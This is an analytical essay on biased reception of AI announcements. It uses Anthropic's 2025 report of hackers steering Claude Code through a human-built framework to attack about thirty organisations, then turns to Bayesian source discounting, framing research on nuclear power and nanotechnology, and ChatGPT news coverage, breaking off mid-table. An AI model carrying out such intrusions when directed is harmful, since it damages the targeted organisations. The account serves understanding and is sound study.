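# Bias in how specialists and the public receive announcements about AI capabilities and AI safety

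## What makes a reception biased, and how it can be shown

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), AI researchers and campaigners for limits on AI all make public statements about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. A capability announcement is a public statement that an AI system can do something it could not do before, or cannot do something people thought it could. A safety announcement is a public statement that a system, or AI development as a whole, is dangerous or has become safer. Few people who hear these statements can test them, so most rely on who is speaking, what they already believed, what their political side thinks and how a journalist reported the story. This is often sensible, but sometimes it makes the reception biased, meaning that it repeatedly moves belief or doubt away from the evidence in the same direction.

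On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an announcement about both AI capabilities and AI safety. It described a spying operation in which hackers, whom the company believed to be working for the Chinese state, used its programming tool Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic wrote that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Some readers took the report as proof of a threat, while others saw it as advertising. Chris Murphy, a Democratic US senator, warned about unregulated AI the same day, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, said the company was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so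 that regulation would eliminate open source models, which anyone may download and run. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* opens with his remark, and The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* contrasts it with Murphy's call for tougher rules. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* raises a more ordinary suspicion, that AI firms and security firms both attract customers when people fear AI hackers.

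### From the company's post to the public

Anthropic's staff had the best information about the attack because they could see how the hackers had used Claude, but the first version of their announcement still contained a mistake. It gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, when there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later in a note at the bottom of the page. Anyone who had read only Thursday's version, or a news story based on it, was left with the wrong figure.

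Journalists could confirm that Anthropic had made the claims, question the company further and call other people. They could not find out who the targets were, or how the company had noticed the hackers and traced them to China, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, complained of "accusations made without evidence". In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained that people had built the software framework that steered Claude, and that this was the hardest part. A human operator also chose the targets and reviewed Claude's findings before each next step. Klein estimated that the job would have taken about ten people without Claude. His account was consistent with Anthropic's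 post, which also mentioned the human decision points, but it left a different impression from the company's phrase "without substantial human intervention".

On social media, claims mostly circulate without the documents behind them. OpenAI's post of 6 October 2026 about a batch of new mathematical results drew 15.2 million views, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained of an "ignorant cheering section" that applauded without asking basic scientific questions. A commentator who knows what a proper report contains can identify missing information without being able to supply it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, could not examine the unreleased model, but he could list what OpenAI had left out, such as the procedure it had used and how often that procedure failed.

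Specialists are people who work in the field needed to check the claim, which for Anthropic's report is computer security. Researchers in that field look for "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that let a defender search for the same intruder elsewhere. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, found none in the report. Klein answered that Anthropic had passed them privately to firms and laboratories with which it has sharing agreements. So some specialists could check part of the story while others, just as competent, could not, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which kind was speaking. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, observed that respected experts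 were meanwhile urging defenders to invest before the onslaught came.

Public evidence about cyberattacks that use AI is usually thin. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public ledger of attacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, and by 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries. Only 57 had two or more independent publishers, 201 had one, and 31 were known only through an incident database, so believing a typical entry means trusting one organisation. The ledger grades 146 entries as "confirmed", but a statement from the AI model's own provider is enough for that grade if it is backed by something like the provider's usage records.

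Lay readers, including most journalists and politicians, lack the training to check a claim themselves. They end up with a headline and a few quotations. They can still ask whether anyone without a stake in the claim agrees with it, whether the source's earlier claims held up, and whether the source would have made this claim even if it were false.

### What counts as bias

Reception of an announcement is biased when people systematically believe or doubt it more than the available evidence supports, and something other than that evidence determines the direction of the error.

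A bias must be systematic. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) reviews a century of psychological research and concludes that a deviation is an interesting bias only if it appears on average across a broad range of cases and reduces accuracy, meaning that some actual procedure would do better. A single overreaction by a senator, if it was an overreaction, does not meet this standard, nor does a single sneer from a scientist.

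In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly similarly describes bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness. He counts truth among these norms, so a person whose evidence misleads her counts as biased. A critic of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that people who once believed the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had and were not biased. The definition above is consistent with the critic's view because its standard is the evidence available at the time, even if the truth turns out to be different. The same critic imagines a basketball referee who repeatedly makes one particular wrong call against both teams equally. He is incompetent but favours neither team, and cases like his are the reason the definition includes direction. Similarly, a reader who muddles every statistic she meets will misjudge many announcements,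 but she is biased only if her mistakes reliably help one side.

Honest uncertainty can look like bias to people who have made up their minds. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. She also wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were. She was right that this evidence was missing, but an alarmed reader may think she was stalling.

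People's values can also divide them even when they agree on the facts. Murphy and LeCun could agree on every fact about the intrusion and still disagree about whether the law should restrict open source models, because one may give more weight to security and the other to the freedom to build. Hahn and Harris complain that research on motivated reasoning fails to separate beliefs about facts, which can be wrong, from attitudes, for which there may be no objective standard. LeCun's sentence contains both a claim about the studies, that they are "dubious," and a policy preference, his objection to regulation.

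Some errors are also unavoidable, because even the best guess from incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong. Part of Anthropic's case against China was circumstantial. The hackers mostly kept office hours, did not work weekends and seemed to go quiet on a Chinese holiday. Spies from another country could fake that schedule. If they did, an analyst who blamed China would have been wrong despite reasoning well.

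Hype is publicity that raises expectations beyond what the evidence at the time supports, so it is a feature of the announcement, not of its reception. (The hype cycle is a popular model in which expectations rise sharply, collapse and then recover. Criti-hype is criticism that assumes a technology is as powerful as advertised and so helps to advertise it.) A reader who has seen only enthusiastic coverage, and had no reason to suspect a slant, may believe too much without reasoning badly. Hahn and Harris quote a phrase for a closely related case, "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence". The distinction matters in practice because better coverage would correct this reader's beliefs but would do little for a reader who distorts whatever she reads.

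### What an interested party's word is worth

Source discounting means believing a claim less because the speaker gains if people believe it. The size of the discount can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The calculation uses three probabilities: how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the speaker would be to announce it if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

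Suppose the prior is 20 percent, and the company would announce with 90 percent probability if the claim were true and 30 percent if it were false. Then

P(true | announced) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Of a hundred such claims, 20 are true, and the company announces 18 of them. The other 80 are false, and it announces 24 of those. That makes 42 announcements, of which 18 are true, so a reader who hears one should raise their belief in the claim from 20 percent to about 43 percent, which still leaves it more likely false than true.

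Now suppose the company announces a claim with 90 percent probability whether or not it is true. It announces 18 of the 20 true claims and 72 of the 80 false ones, so 20 percent of the announced claims are true, the same share as among all the claims, and the reader learns nothing from an announcement. How much the reader learns depends on the ratio between the chance that a true claim is announced and the chance that a false one is, which is 3 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines a partly reliable source as one that is better than a randomizer but short of a truth-teller. The first company fits that definition, but the second does not because it is no better than a randomizer.

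An interest in being believed can therefore make an announcement worthless as evidence, but it cannot by itself make the claim less likely than it was before. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) treats courtroom testimony the same way, giving the word of a discredited witness little or no effect on belief in the hypothesis. An announcement would count against a claim only if the company were more likely to make it when the claim was false than when it was true. If the two chances were swapped, to 30 percent if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false, belief would fall to about 8 percent, but it is hard to think of a company that behaves like this.

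People often treat a source's interest in a claim as evidence that the claim is false. A reader who reasons that "Anthropic profits from fear, so the attack did not happen as described" ends up thinking the attack less likely than she did before the announcement, but that motive only justifies discounting the announcement and returning to her earlier view. Beaumont's complaint about the missing technical traces was a much better reason for doubt, because it concerned the evidence. The same discount applies to everyone. LeCun's employer had released open models and stood to lose from rules against them. A reader who discounts both Anthropic and LeCun for their interests, and knows nothing else, should return to the view she held before hearing either.

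Some statements deserve less of a discount. Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes invented login details and had presented public information as secret. A company promoting its product has little reason to make that up, so the ratio is higher (though such admissions can also make the rest of a report look candid). Independent checks are stronger evidence still. If an outside laboratory confirms 80 percent of true claims and wrongly confirms 10 percent of false ones, its confirmation would raise the reader at 43 percent to about 86, and the reader still at 20 percent to about 67. Both would then think the claim is probably true, despite starting with quite different opinions of the company.

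The weak point is that nobody has measured the 90 and the 30 for any AI company. Readers have to guess them from the company's past record, and reasonable people will guess differently. The content of a claim is also evidence about the speaker. If a stranger reports something very unlikely, it makes sense to believe the thing a little more and the stranger a little less. Hahn and Harris describe a computer simulation by Erik Olsson in which agents who followed Bayes' rule perfectly judged each other in this way. Most of them converged on the truth, but a minority ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed.

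### Frames, motivated reasoning and party cues

A frame is the choice of what a story is about, and it determines which facts seem relevant. If Anthropic's report is framed as a story about danger, the story emphasizes the figure of 80 to 90 percent. A story about rivalry with China emphasizes the attribution, and one about corporate influence emphasizes Anthropic's stake in regulation. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) presents hacking by AI agents as something that familiar security and policy measures can largely control, while other writers expect a catastrophe. Companies also frame their products. In *Anthropic Says the House Is on Fire*, Wright (2026) contrasts American marketing that dwells on danger with Chinese marketing that promises freedom. A writer can frame a story heavily without printing a false sentence, but readers go wrong when they treat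 the facts outside the frame as if they did not exist.

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suits one's identity, interests or earlier view. In a 1990 review that Hahn and Harris take as their starting point, the psychologist Ziva Kunda held that people draw a desired conclusion only if they can build a case that would "persuade a dispassionate observer". The bias mostly enters earlier, when people choose which question to ask and which evidence to consider. An investor in AI companies may ask whether there is any sign that a new system works, an illustrator who fears for her job may ask whether there is any sign that it doesn't, and both will find some. Researchers disagree about how far this distorts beliefs overall. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, list motivated reasoning among the well-established forms of bias, while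 Hahn and Harris judge the evidence for it considerably weaker than psychologists have assumed.

A party cue is a signal of where a political party or its leaders stand, which supporters use to form their own opinion. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) records that on 14 October 2025, a month before Anthropic's report, the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture means bending the rules in one's own favour.) A Republican who knew nothing about computer security therefore had a cue for judging the report before it was published. A voter with no time to study the matter may reasonably rely on someone she trusts, and Bayes' rule treats that person as one more source of evidence. Following the cue becomes bias when it changes her opinion more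 than the trusted person's knowledge of the subject can justify.

### Three ways to look for bias

One method is to record how people first reacted to real announcements, then wait to see who was right. If a group repeatedly errs in the same direction, something is skewing its judgment. The drawback is hindsight, because later events can change which side looks right, as they did after Anthropic's report. Early in 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, found that fully "autonomous attacks remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That seemed to support those who doubted Anthropic's report. Those who believed it could point to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry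 in a public catalogue of hacking operations, although the entry follows Anthropic's account so closely that it may add no independent evidence. Then in November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe to be the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

The attack that Google found does not show that the doubters of 2025 had been wrong all along. Different hackers carried it out a year later with different tools, so it has no bearing on how much of the work Claude did in September 2025. Before that attack, Google's trackers had mostly seen attackers use AI to speed up jobs that people still directed. Doubters who said in 2025 that full automation had not arrived were right, but any who said it was decades away were badly wrong. An outcome can settle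 only a dated claim that somebody actually made, and people's memories are a poor record of what they used to think.

A sound judgement can also turn out wrong by bad luck, so forecasters score probabilities over many claims. Someone who gives a claim probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it proves true and p² if it proves false. Suppose one claim in five of a certain type holds up. On that claim, a cautious reader who always answers 20 percent receives a penalty of 0.64, and an enthusiast who always answers 90 percent receives 0.01. Over all five claims, the cautious reader's average penalty is 0.16 and the enthusiast's is 0.65. The method needs a long run of comparable claims, but famous AI announcements are few and not much alike, so the choice of which ones to score can determine who appears to be the better judge.

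Experimenters avoid the problem of hindsight by giving people the same claim under different sources or frames. They might show several hundred readers one paragraph about an AI-run attack and attribute it at random to an AI company, a university or a government agency. Because the labels are random, they must account for any consistent difference in belief. However, the setting is artificial. Participants read one paragraph, with no rival account and no friends arguing about it, and nothing depends on their answer. Hahn and Harris add that experiments on how people select information typically tell participants beforehand which items will agree with them, which people seldom know outside an experiment. Readers also *should* believe different sources to different degrees, as the arithmetic of source discounting shows, so a gap between the university and the company is not enough to show bias.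 The experimenter has to argue that the gap is bigger than the sources' reliability warrants, or that people discount sources they dislike but not sources they like that have an equal stake in the claim.

The remaining approach is to give the same evidence to different groups, such as AI enthusiasts and sceptics, and see whether they respond differently. But the groups may start from different and equally reasonable priors. Suppose two readers both accept the 90 and 30 percent figures from the earlier example. One begins at 5 percent and should end near 14, while the other begins at 50 and should end at 75. The gap between them grows from 45 points to 61, though both have reasoned correctly. If they also differ in how far they trust the source, even mixed evidence need not cancel out for them. Psychologists often infer bias when people with opposed views rate the same studies differently,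 an effect they call biased assimilation. Hahn and Harris think this inference is too quick, for the reason above. They make a similar point about optimism research: simulated agents that are rational by construction would appear "optimistic" on some standard measures, so the same result in people does not show that they are irrational.

There are partial remedies. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?*, compared people's final political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark instead of with each other, and found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking tended to end up closer to the benchmark. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order of information. A Bayesian should reach the same belief whether she hears an argument before or after a party's endorsement. If people judge the argument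 differently when they hear the endorsement first, motivation may be the reason. Forgetting can also make the order matter, so it helps that Little and Nunnari randomly vary whether the endorsement is partisan.

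## Nuclear power and nanotechnology: how opinion formed on earlier technologies

Nobody yet knows how opinion about AI will settle, but nuclear power and nanotechnology have longer records. Americans argued about nuclear power for decades, so researchers can compare news coverage with a long series of polls. Nanotechnology, which means making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, reached the news in the early 2000s, when most people had heard little or nothing about it. Psychologists could therefore watch opinions form almost from the beginning. Some of them expected a controversy like the one over nuclear power, but it did not happen.

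### Seven stories about nuclear power

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani followed the nuclear argument from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 to the years after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. They examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, all of which reached a general American audience. They sorted this material into "packages", each made up of a central frame and the slogans, pictures and historical comparisons that usually go with it, so a reader can recognise the whole argument from one cartoon.

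The "progress" package was the oldest and had almost no competition for about two decades. It presented nuclear power as part of society's commitment to technological development and economic growth, in the spirit of the 1956 Disney children's book *Our Friend the Atom*. It portrayed opponents as people who feared change. The "energy independence" package, which presented reactors as a way to stop depending on foreign governments, gained ground after Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States in 1973.

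Critics of nuclear power used several packages that had little in common. In the runaway technology package, nuclear power was a force that people had released and could no longer control, like Frankenstein's monster or a genie let out of its bottle. Critics who used the public accountability package blamed companies for putting profit before safety and officials for failing to stop them. Some critics thought reactors were a bad investment. Others wanted "soft paths", meaning conservation and small renewable sources, as part of a different way of life. Those who used the devil's bargain package accepted that nuclear power had real benefits but thought it would later do society terrible harm.

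A frame is therefore different from a position for or against nuclear power. Someone who worries about public accountability might accept a reactor under an honest regulator, and someone who believes in the devil's bargain could vote either way. Two opponents of nuclear power can also hold different frames, and so respond differently to the same news without either being biased. A safer reactor design is good evidence against the runaway story, but it is not evidence of whether the company that runs the reactor is honest.

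### What an accident meant

In October 1966 some of the fuel melted in the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit. The national media paid little attention. Gamson and Modigliani link this to the dominance of the "progress" package, which framed nuclear power as technological progress. Journalists had no familiar story in which a damaged reactor was evidence about nuclear power in general.

Journalists already had several frames for nuclear power when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water on 28 March 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant and the attempt to hide it, had opened twelve days earlier. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how journalists interpreted the accident mainly through two of these frames, public accountability and runaway technology. *Time* put an ominous picture of the plant on its cover with the headline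 "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters went on to find construction flaws and bad management at other plants around the country. Chernobyl later strengthened both frames.

Supporters of nuclear power could reconcile the accidents with their views. They took Three Mile Island as proof that the safety systems worked, because little radiation escaped even after a string of errors. After Chernobyl, they pointed out that the Soviet reactor lacked the heavy containment building that surrounds American reactors. Neither argument was unreasonable. Supporters and opponents relied on mostly the same facts, but how they framed the issue determined which facts seemed important to them.

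Later findings partly supported both sides. Most studies of people living near Three Mile Island found no detectable rise in cancer, which supported the reassuring view of the health effects. But people who said in 1979 that the reactor had never been in serious trouble were wrong. When engineers lowered a camera into it in 1982, they saw far more damage than they had expected, and they eventually established that about half the core had melted.

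### Why the polls do not show that coverage changed minds

In 1971, 58 percent of Americans polled said they would accept a nuclear plant in their community, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, 28 percent were willing and 63 percent were opposed. Opinion had started to turn earlier in the 1970s, before the accident. Media coverage had also changed by then and no longer framed nuclear power only as progress. Gamson and Modigliani think the coverage helps to explain both the early decline in support and its partial recovery after publicity about the accident died down.

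They treat media discourse and public opinion as two parallel systems that affect each other, and do not claim that the coverage caused the change. An editor who notices that readers are worried may print more worried stories, and a cartoonist can only draw a genie if readers already know what it stands for. Outside events could also have changed both at the same time. During the 1970s, reactors went far over budget, the Vietnam War and Watergate damaged trust in the government, and a protest movement grew up around nuclear sites.

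The protest movement could reach people directly, without the media. The thesis *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* adapts Gamson and Modigliani's method to the rhetoric of nuclear opponents. It identifies four successive anti-nuclear packages and concludes that this rhetoric existed beyond what the media reported. A voter and a journalist could both have picked up the runaway argument from the same leaflet.

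The data also don't connect a particular person's views to what that person had read, because the polls show only what the country thought and the packages show only what the media printed. Gamson later tried to study this connection more closely by listening to small groups of working people discuss nuclear power and other issues. In *Talking Politics* (1992) he reported that they combined material from the media with their own experience and popular wisdom. Experiments make it easier to measure how much a story changes opinion.

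Even a proven effect of coverage would not show that readers were biased, since the slant may have been in the coverage. The Los Angeles Times cites a 13-year study of seven major news outlets that found a "predominantly negative spin" in their reporting on nuclear energy. The public's fear also faded. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* reports that by 2021, 57 percent of Americans rated the safety of nuclear plants high and 19 percent rated it low. (The firm has long polled for the nuclear industry, so the usual discount applies.)

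### Giving people two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Early polls found that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, but those who did viewed it most favourably. Many commentators concluded that others would also come to favour it as they learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), a short article in *Nature Nanotechnology*, calls this prediction the "familiarity hypothesis" and describes an experiment that tested it. The working paper by Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, gives the details.

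The team, led by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, surveyed 1,862 Americans online in December 2006. In the larger of two groups, about 1,500 people, 53 percent had heard nothing about nanotechnology and 28 percent had heard just a little. This group read only a neutral two-sentence definition. The second group, about 350 people, read the definition plus two paragraphs in random order. One paragraph listed possible benefits, such as stronger materials, faster computers and new treatments for disease. In the other, people read that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether they would be slightly or much greater. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher numbers for benefits.

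They also measured each person's values on a 12-item scale from hierarchical to egalitarian and an 18-item scale from individualist to communitarian. According to Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about danger to their idea of a good society. Individualists resist admitting that an industry is dangerous because doing so would give the government a reason to restrain it. Egalitarians who already resent industry for creating inequality find the same danger easy to believe in.

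The two paragraphs barely changed the mean score, which went from 2.66 to 2.65, but they moved two groups in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians went from 2.73 to 2.57. Without the information, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, though the difference was not significant. With it, they were 0.24 points less favourable.

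The study found little support for the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that people come to favor nanotechnology as they learn about it. Among people who already knew about nanotechnology, 81 percent expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47 percent of the others. But they were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, which learning about nanotechnology cannot explain. Braman and colleagues concluded that some third factor, probably including individualist values, makes people both curious about the technology and relaxed about risk. Among people who had known little or nothing about nanotechnology, the average response was 2.51 whether or not they received the information.

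The split was real but small, with the gap between the two opposed groups moving by 0.32 points on a scale three points long. Only about 350 people read the information, an average of fewer than 90 for each of the four combinations of values. The tests were also one-sided, which makes it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. The split was mostly along the individualist scale, since the difference between hierarchical and egalitarian people was significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Republicans and Democrats both averaged 2.66 without the information. With it, Republicans averaged 2.74 and Democrats 2.62, which was not a significant difference.

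As with readers who start from different priors, the split need not be a sign of bias. Suppose two readers both start out 60 percent sure that the benefits are greater. One thinks that reports of "concerns" are twice as likely when a technology does more harm than good, so the warning paragraph should lower her confidence to about 43 percent. The other thinks that somebody raises concerns about every new product, harmful or not, so he should stay at 60 percent. They now differ by about 17 points, though neither has reasoned badly. Readers can also disagree about whether better sunscreen is worth some loss of privacy, which is partly a question of values.

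### What happened to cultural cognition

Which groups worry more about a technology is less predictable than the nanotechnology result suggests. In 2009 Kahan, Donald Braman and Gregory Mandel surveyed Americans about synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new functions. Hierarchical, conservative and highly religious people, who usually dismiss technological risks, were the most concerned. Values again influenced people's views, but only after they had decided what the technology meant. Synthetic biology probably meant something different to many religious respondents than a faster computer would.

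The psychologist Sander van der Linden objected in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* (2016) that the theory is close to circular. The individualism scale includes, for example, a question about whether the government interferes too much in people's lives. Someone who says yes has already expressed an opinion about regulation, so it isn't very surprising if the same person is relaxed about an industry that regulators might restrain. In one of his best-known later findings, Kahan and his colleagues reported that people who are good with numbers become *more* biased when data bear on a political issue such as gun control. Emil Persson and colleagues tried to replicate this in 2021, using an analysis they had fixed in advance, and did not find the extra bias.

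The general idea that people on both political sides resist unwelcome science has more support. Social Science Space's *Treating Science as Politics Does No One Any Favors* (2015) describes research in which conservatives resisted statements about climate change and evolution, while liberals resisted statements about nuclear power and fracking (pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack rock and release oil or gas).

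### First impressions, warnings and corrections

In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), the political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied how much facts add to arguments about two technologies. One was genetically modified food, on which scientists and the public disagree, and the other was carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms with possible uses in energy production. Participants read arguments for or against a technology, with or without factual evidence. The facts made the arguments little more persuasive. When participants later received new information, those who had already formed a clear opinion interpreted it in favour of that opinion, and could even treat neutral facts as support. This comes closer to demonstrating bias than the nanotechnology split does, because the first opinion came partly from an argument the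 researchers had given them. But someone who found that argument convincing would have some reason to interpret later evidence accordingly.

Bolsen and Druckman then looked for remedies for politicisation in an experiment published in 2015. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen, 2018) summarises it. By politicisation they meant stressing the uncertainty present in all science to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. They surveyed 2,484 people about either fracking or carbon nanotubes and assigned them at random to one of six conditions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) lists between 185 and 213 people for each combination of condition and technology. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

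| What participants received | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicised scientific information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| A warning, then politicised information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicised information, then a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same correction, plus a prompt to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

Politicising the scientific information left people much less favourable to the technology than those who had read nothing. Discounting the favourable report should only have left the two groups with similar views, so the first group needed a separate reason to think badly of the technology, and the mere existence of a dispute is a weak one. Anxiety followed the same pattern. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.20 among people who read the politicised information about nanotubes, 3.02 among those who read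 nothing and 1.54 among those who read only the science.

Warnings worked much better than corrections. For nanotubes, a warning in advance recovered about 82 percent of the support that politicisation had removed, while a correction afterwards recovered about 44 percent. The correction recovered 60 percent when the researchers also encouraged people to form an accurate opinion, for instance by being even-handed.

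The scientific information raised support for nanotubes by about three standard deviations, which is an enormous effect. The average difference in height between men and women is roughly two. Short texts rarely have effects this large, and it would be rash to expect them elsewhere. Bolsen and Druckman's own experiment on climate change, with 924 Democrats and Republicans in July 2014, found much smaller effects. A statement of the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused warming by about half a point among less knowledgeable members of both parties, and by about a third of a point among knowledgeable Democrats. Belief did not change significantly among knowledgeable Republicans. Politicisation eliminated the gain among the less knowledgeable, and neither warnings nor corrections restored it.

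The most likely explanation is that most participants had never thought about nanotubes but had known for years where their party stood on climate change. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Americans were already arguing about fracking, and the warning worked there too. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018) are more hopeful about climate change, and maintain in *Scientific agreement can neutralize politicization of facts* that telling people how much scientists agree can overcome the partisan division.

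### The controversy that never came

Kahan's team warned that nanotechnology could become politically contested, as nuclear power had, though this was not inevitable. John Gastil, a member of the team, suggested in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change once nanotechnology became more prominent. The researchers thought the split might be wider outside the laboratory because people there choose news that suits them.

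Nanotechnology never became a major party issue. In the General Social Survey, a large national survey, opinions about it differed little by party or religion, while opinions about climate change divided along party lines. The experiment had one group read about the risks, but most people outside the experiment never read about them, and party leaders gave them no reason to. Bill Clinton launched the federal nanotechnology programme and George W. Bush signed the law that expanded it, so neither party's supporters had a cue to oppose it.

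Polarisation over technology looks more common than it is because people remember the fight over nuclear power and forget the many technologies that never caused one. Kahan later made a related criticism of his field in *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge—and Ignorance*, which uses a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans to show that some risks divide people by political outlook and others do not. It argues that scholars' fixation on controversies is holding back research into what causes them. Predictions about the politics of AI based on nuclear power alone also leave out the technologies that never became controversial.

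Conflict is more likely over AI than over nanotechnology because AI is constantly in the news, it may affect people's jobs, and American politicians have already taken sides on it, though the party differences are still unsettled. But the public could also judge AI better, because anyone can give a chatbot a task and see whether it succeeds, while nobody could test a reactor or a nanotube at home. Such tests help people assess claims that a model can write a contract or fix a program, but don't help much with claims about cyberattacks or human extinction.

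The research on warnings applies poorly to most AI announcements because it assumes a scientific consensus worth protecting. When Anthropic described the Chinese hacking campaign in 2025, outside specialists had no consensus about it, and most lacked the evidence to form one. A company could still warn its readers that critics would try to "politicise" the findings, and the experiment gives some reason to think this would work. The warning would work just as well if the critics were right, since Bolsen and Druckman measured support and anxiety, not whether anyone's beliefs had become more accurate. Campaigners could do the same by telling supporters in advance that any reassuring evidence will come from people paid by the industry.

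*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* asks how the public would respond to a "warning shot", a major accident caused by AI that stops short of an existential catastrophe. It gives 95 percent confidence that such events can influence the public quickly and strongly, and adds that the response depends heavily on what people were already saying about the risk, including in fiction. The second claim has better support in the nuclear record. Opinion was already turning against nuclear power before Three Mile Island, whereas the partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit got little notice in 1966, when few people knew stories that would have helped them make sense of it. People have known stories about machines out of control for generations, so an AI accident would probably get the attention that the Fermi accident did not. Those stories could also lead people to blame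 a runaway machine for an accident that was really caused by ordinary careless management.

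## How newspapers covered ChatGPT and its successors

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users by the following February. Users could judge its answers for themselves, but many relied on the news to learn how it worked, who stood to gain from it and what might come next. Researchers who have examined the coverage disagree about the common complaint that journalists hyped AI by repeating what companies told them. Some found that newspapers passed on the industry's claims with few questions, while others found the coverage cautious or even disappointed. The teams read different newspapers from different years and meant different things by hype.

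### The news before ChatGPT

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets, counting topics and sources and reading the articles for themes. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 33 percent of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the products ranged from running shoes to sex robots, and 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

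These counts show that companies largely chose what the news was about. They do not show that the articles were wrong, since a reporter can write a sceptical story about a product launch and a gullible one about a university laboratory. Brennen and his co-authors also concluded that journalists often amplified self-interested claims, but they based this on their reading of the articles, which involves more judgement than counting. Nielsen later defended that conclusion with wider evidence in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, including a review of 30 studies in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found mostly positive coverage that treated AI as an economic matter. Most of the research he relies on predates the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT.

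Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, reached a different conclusion about three American dailies. Three graduate students coded 208 articles on 40 points, including whether costs or benefits predominated and whether the language was grandiose or disappointed. The coders agreed closely, with most items scoring above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the study can serve only as a baseline for later coverage.

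| Articles (number) | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
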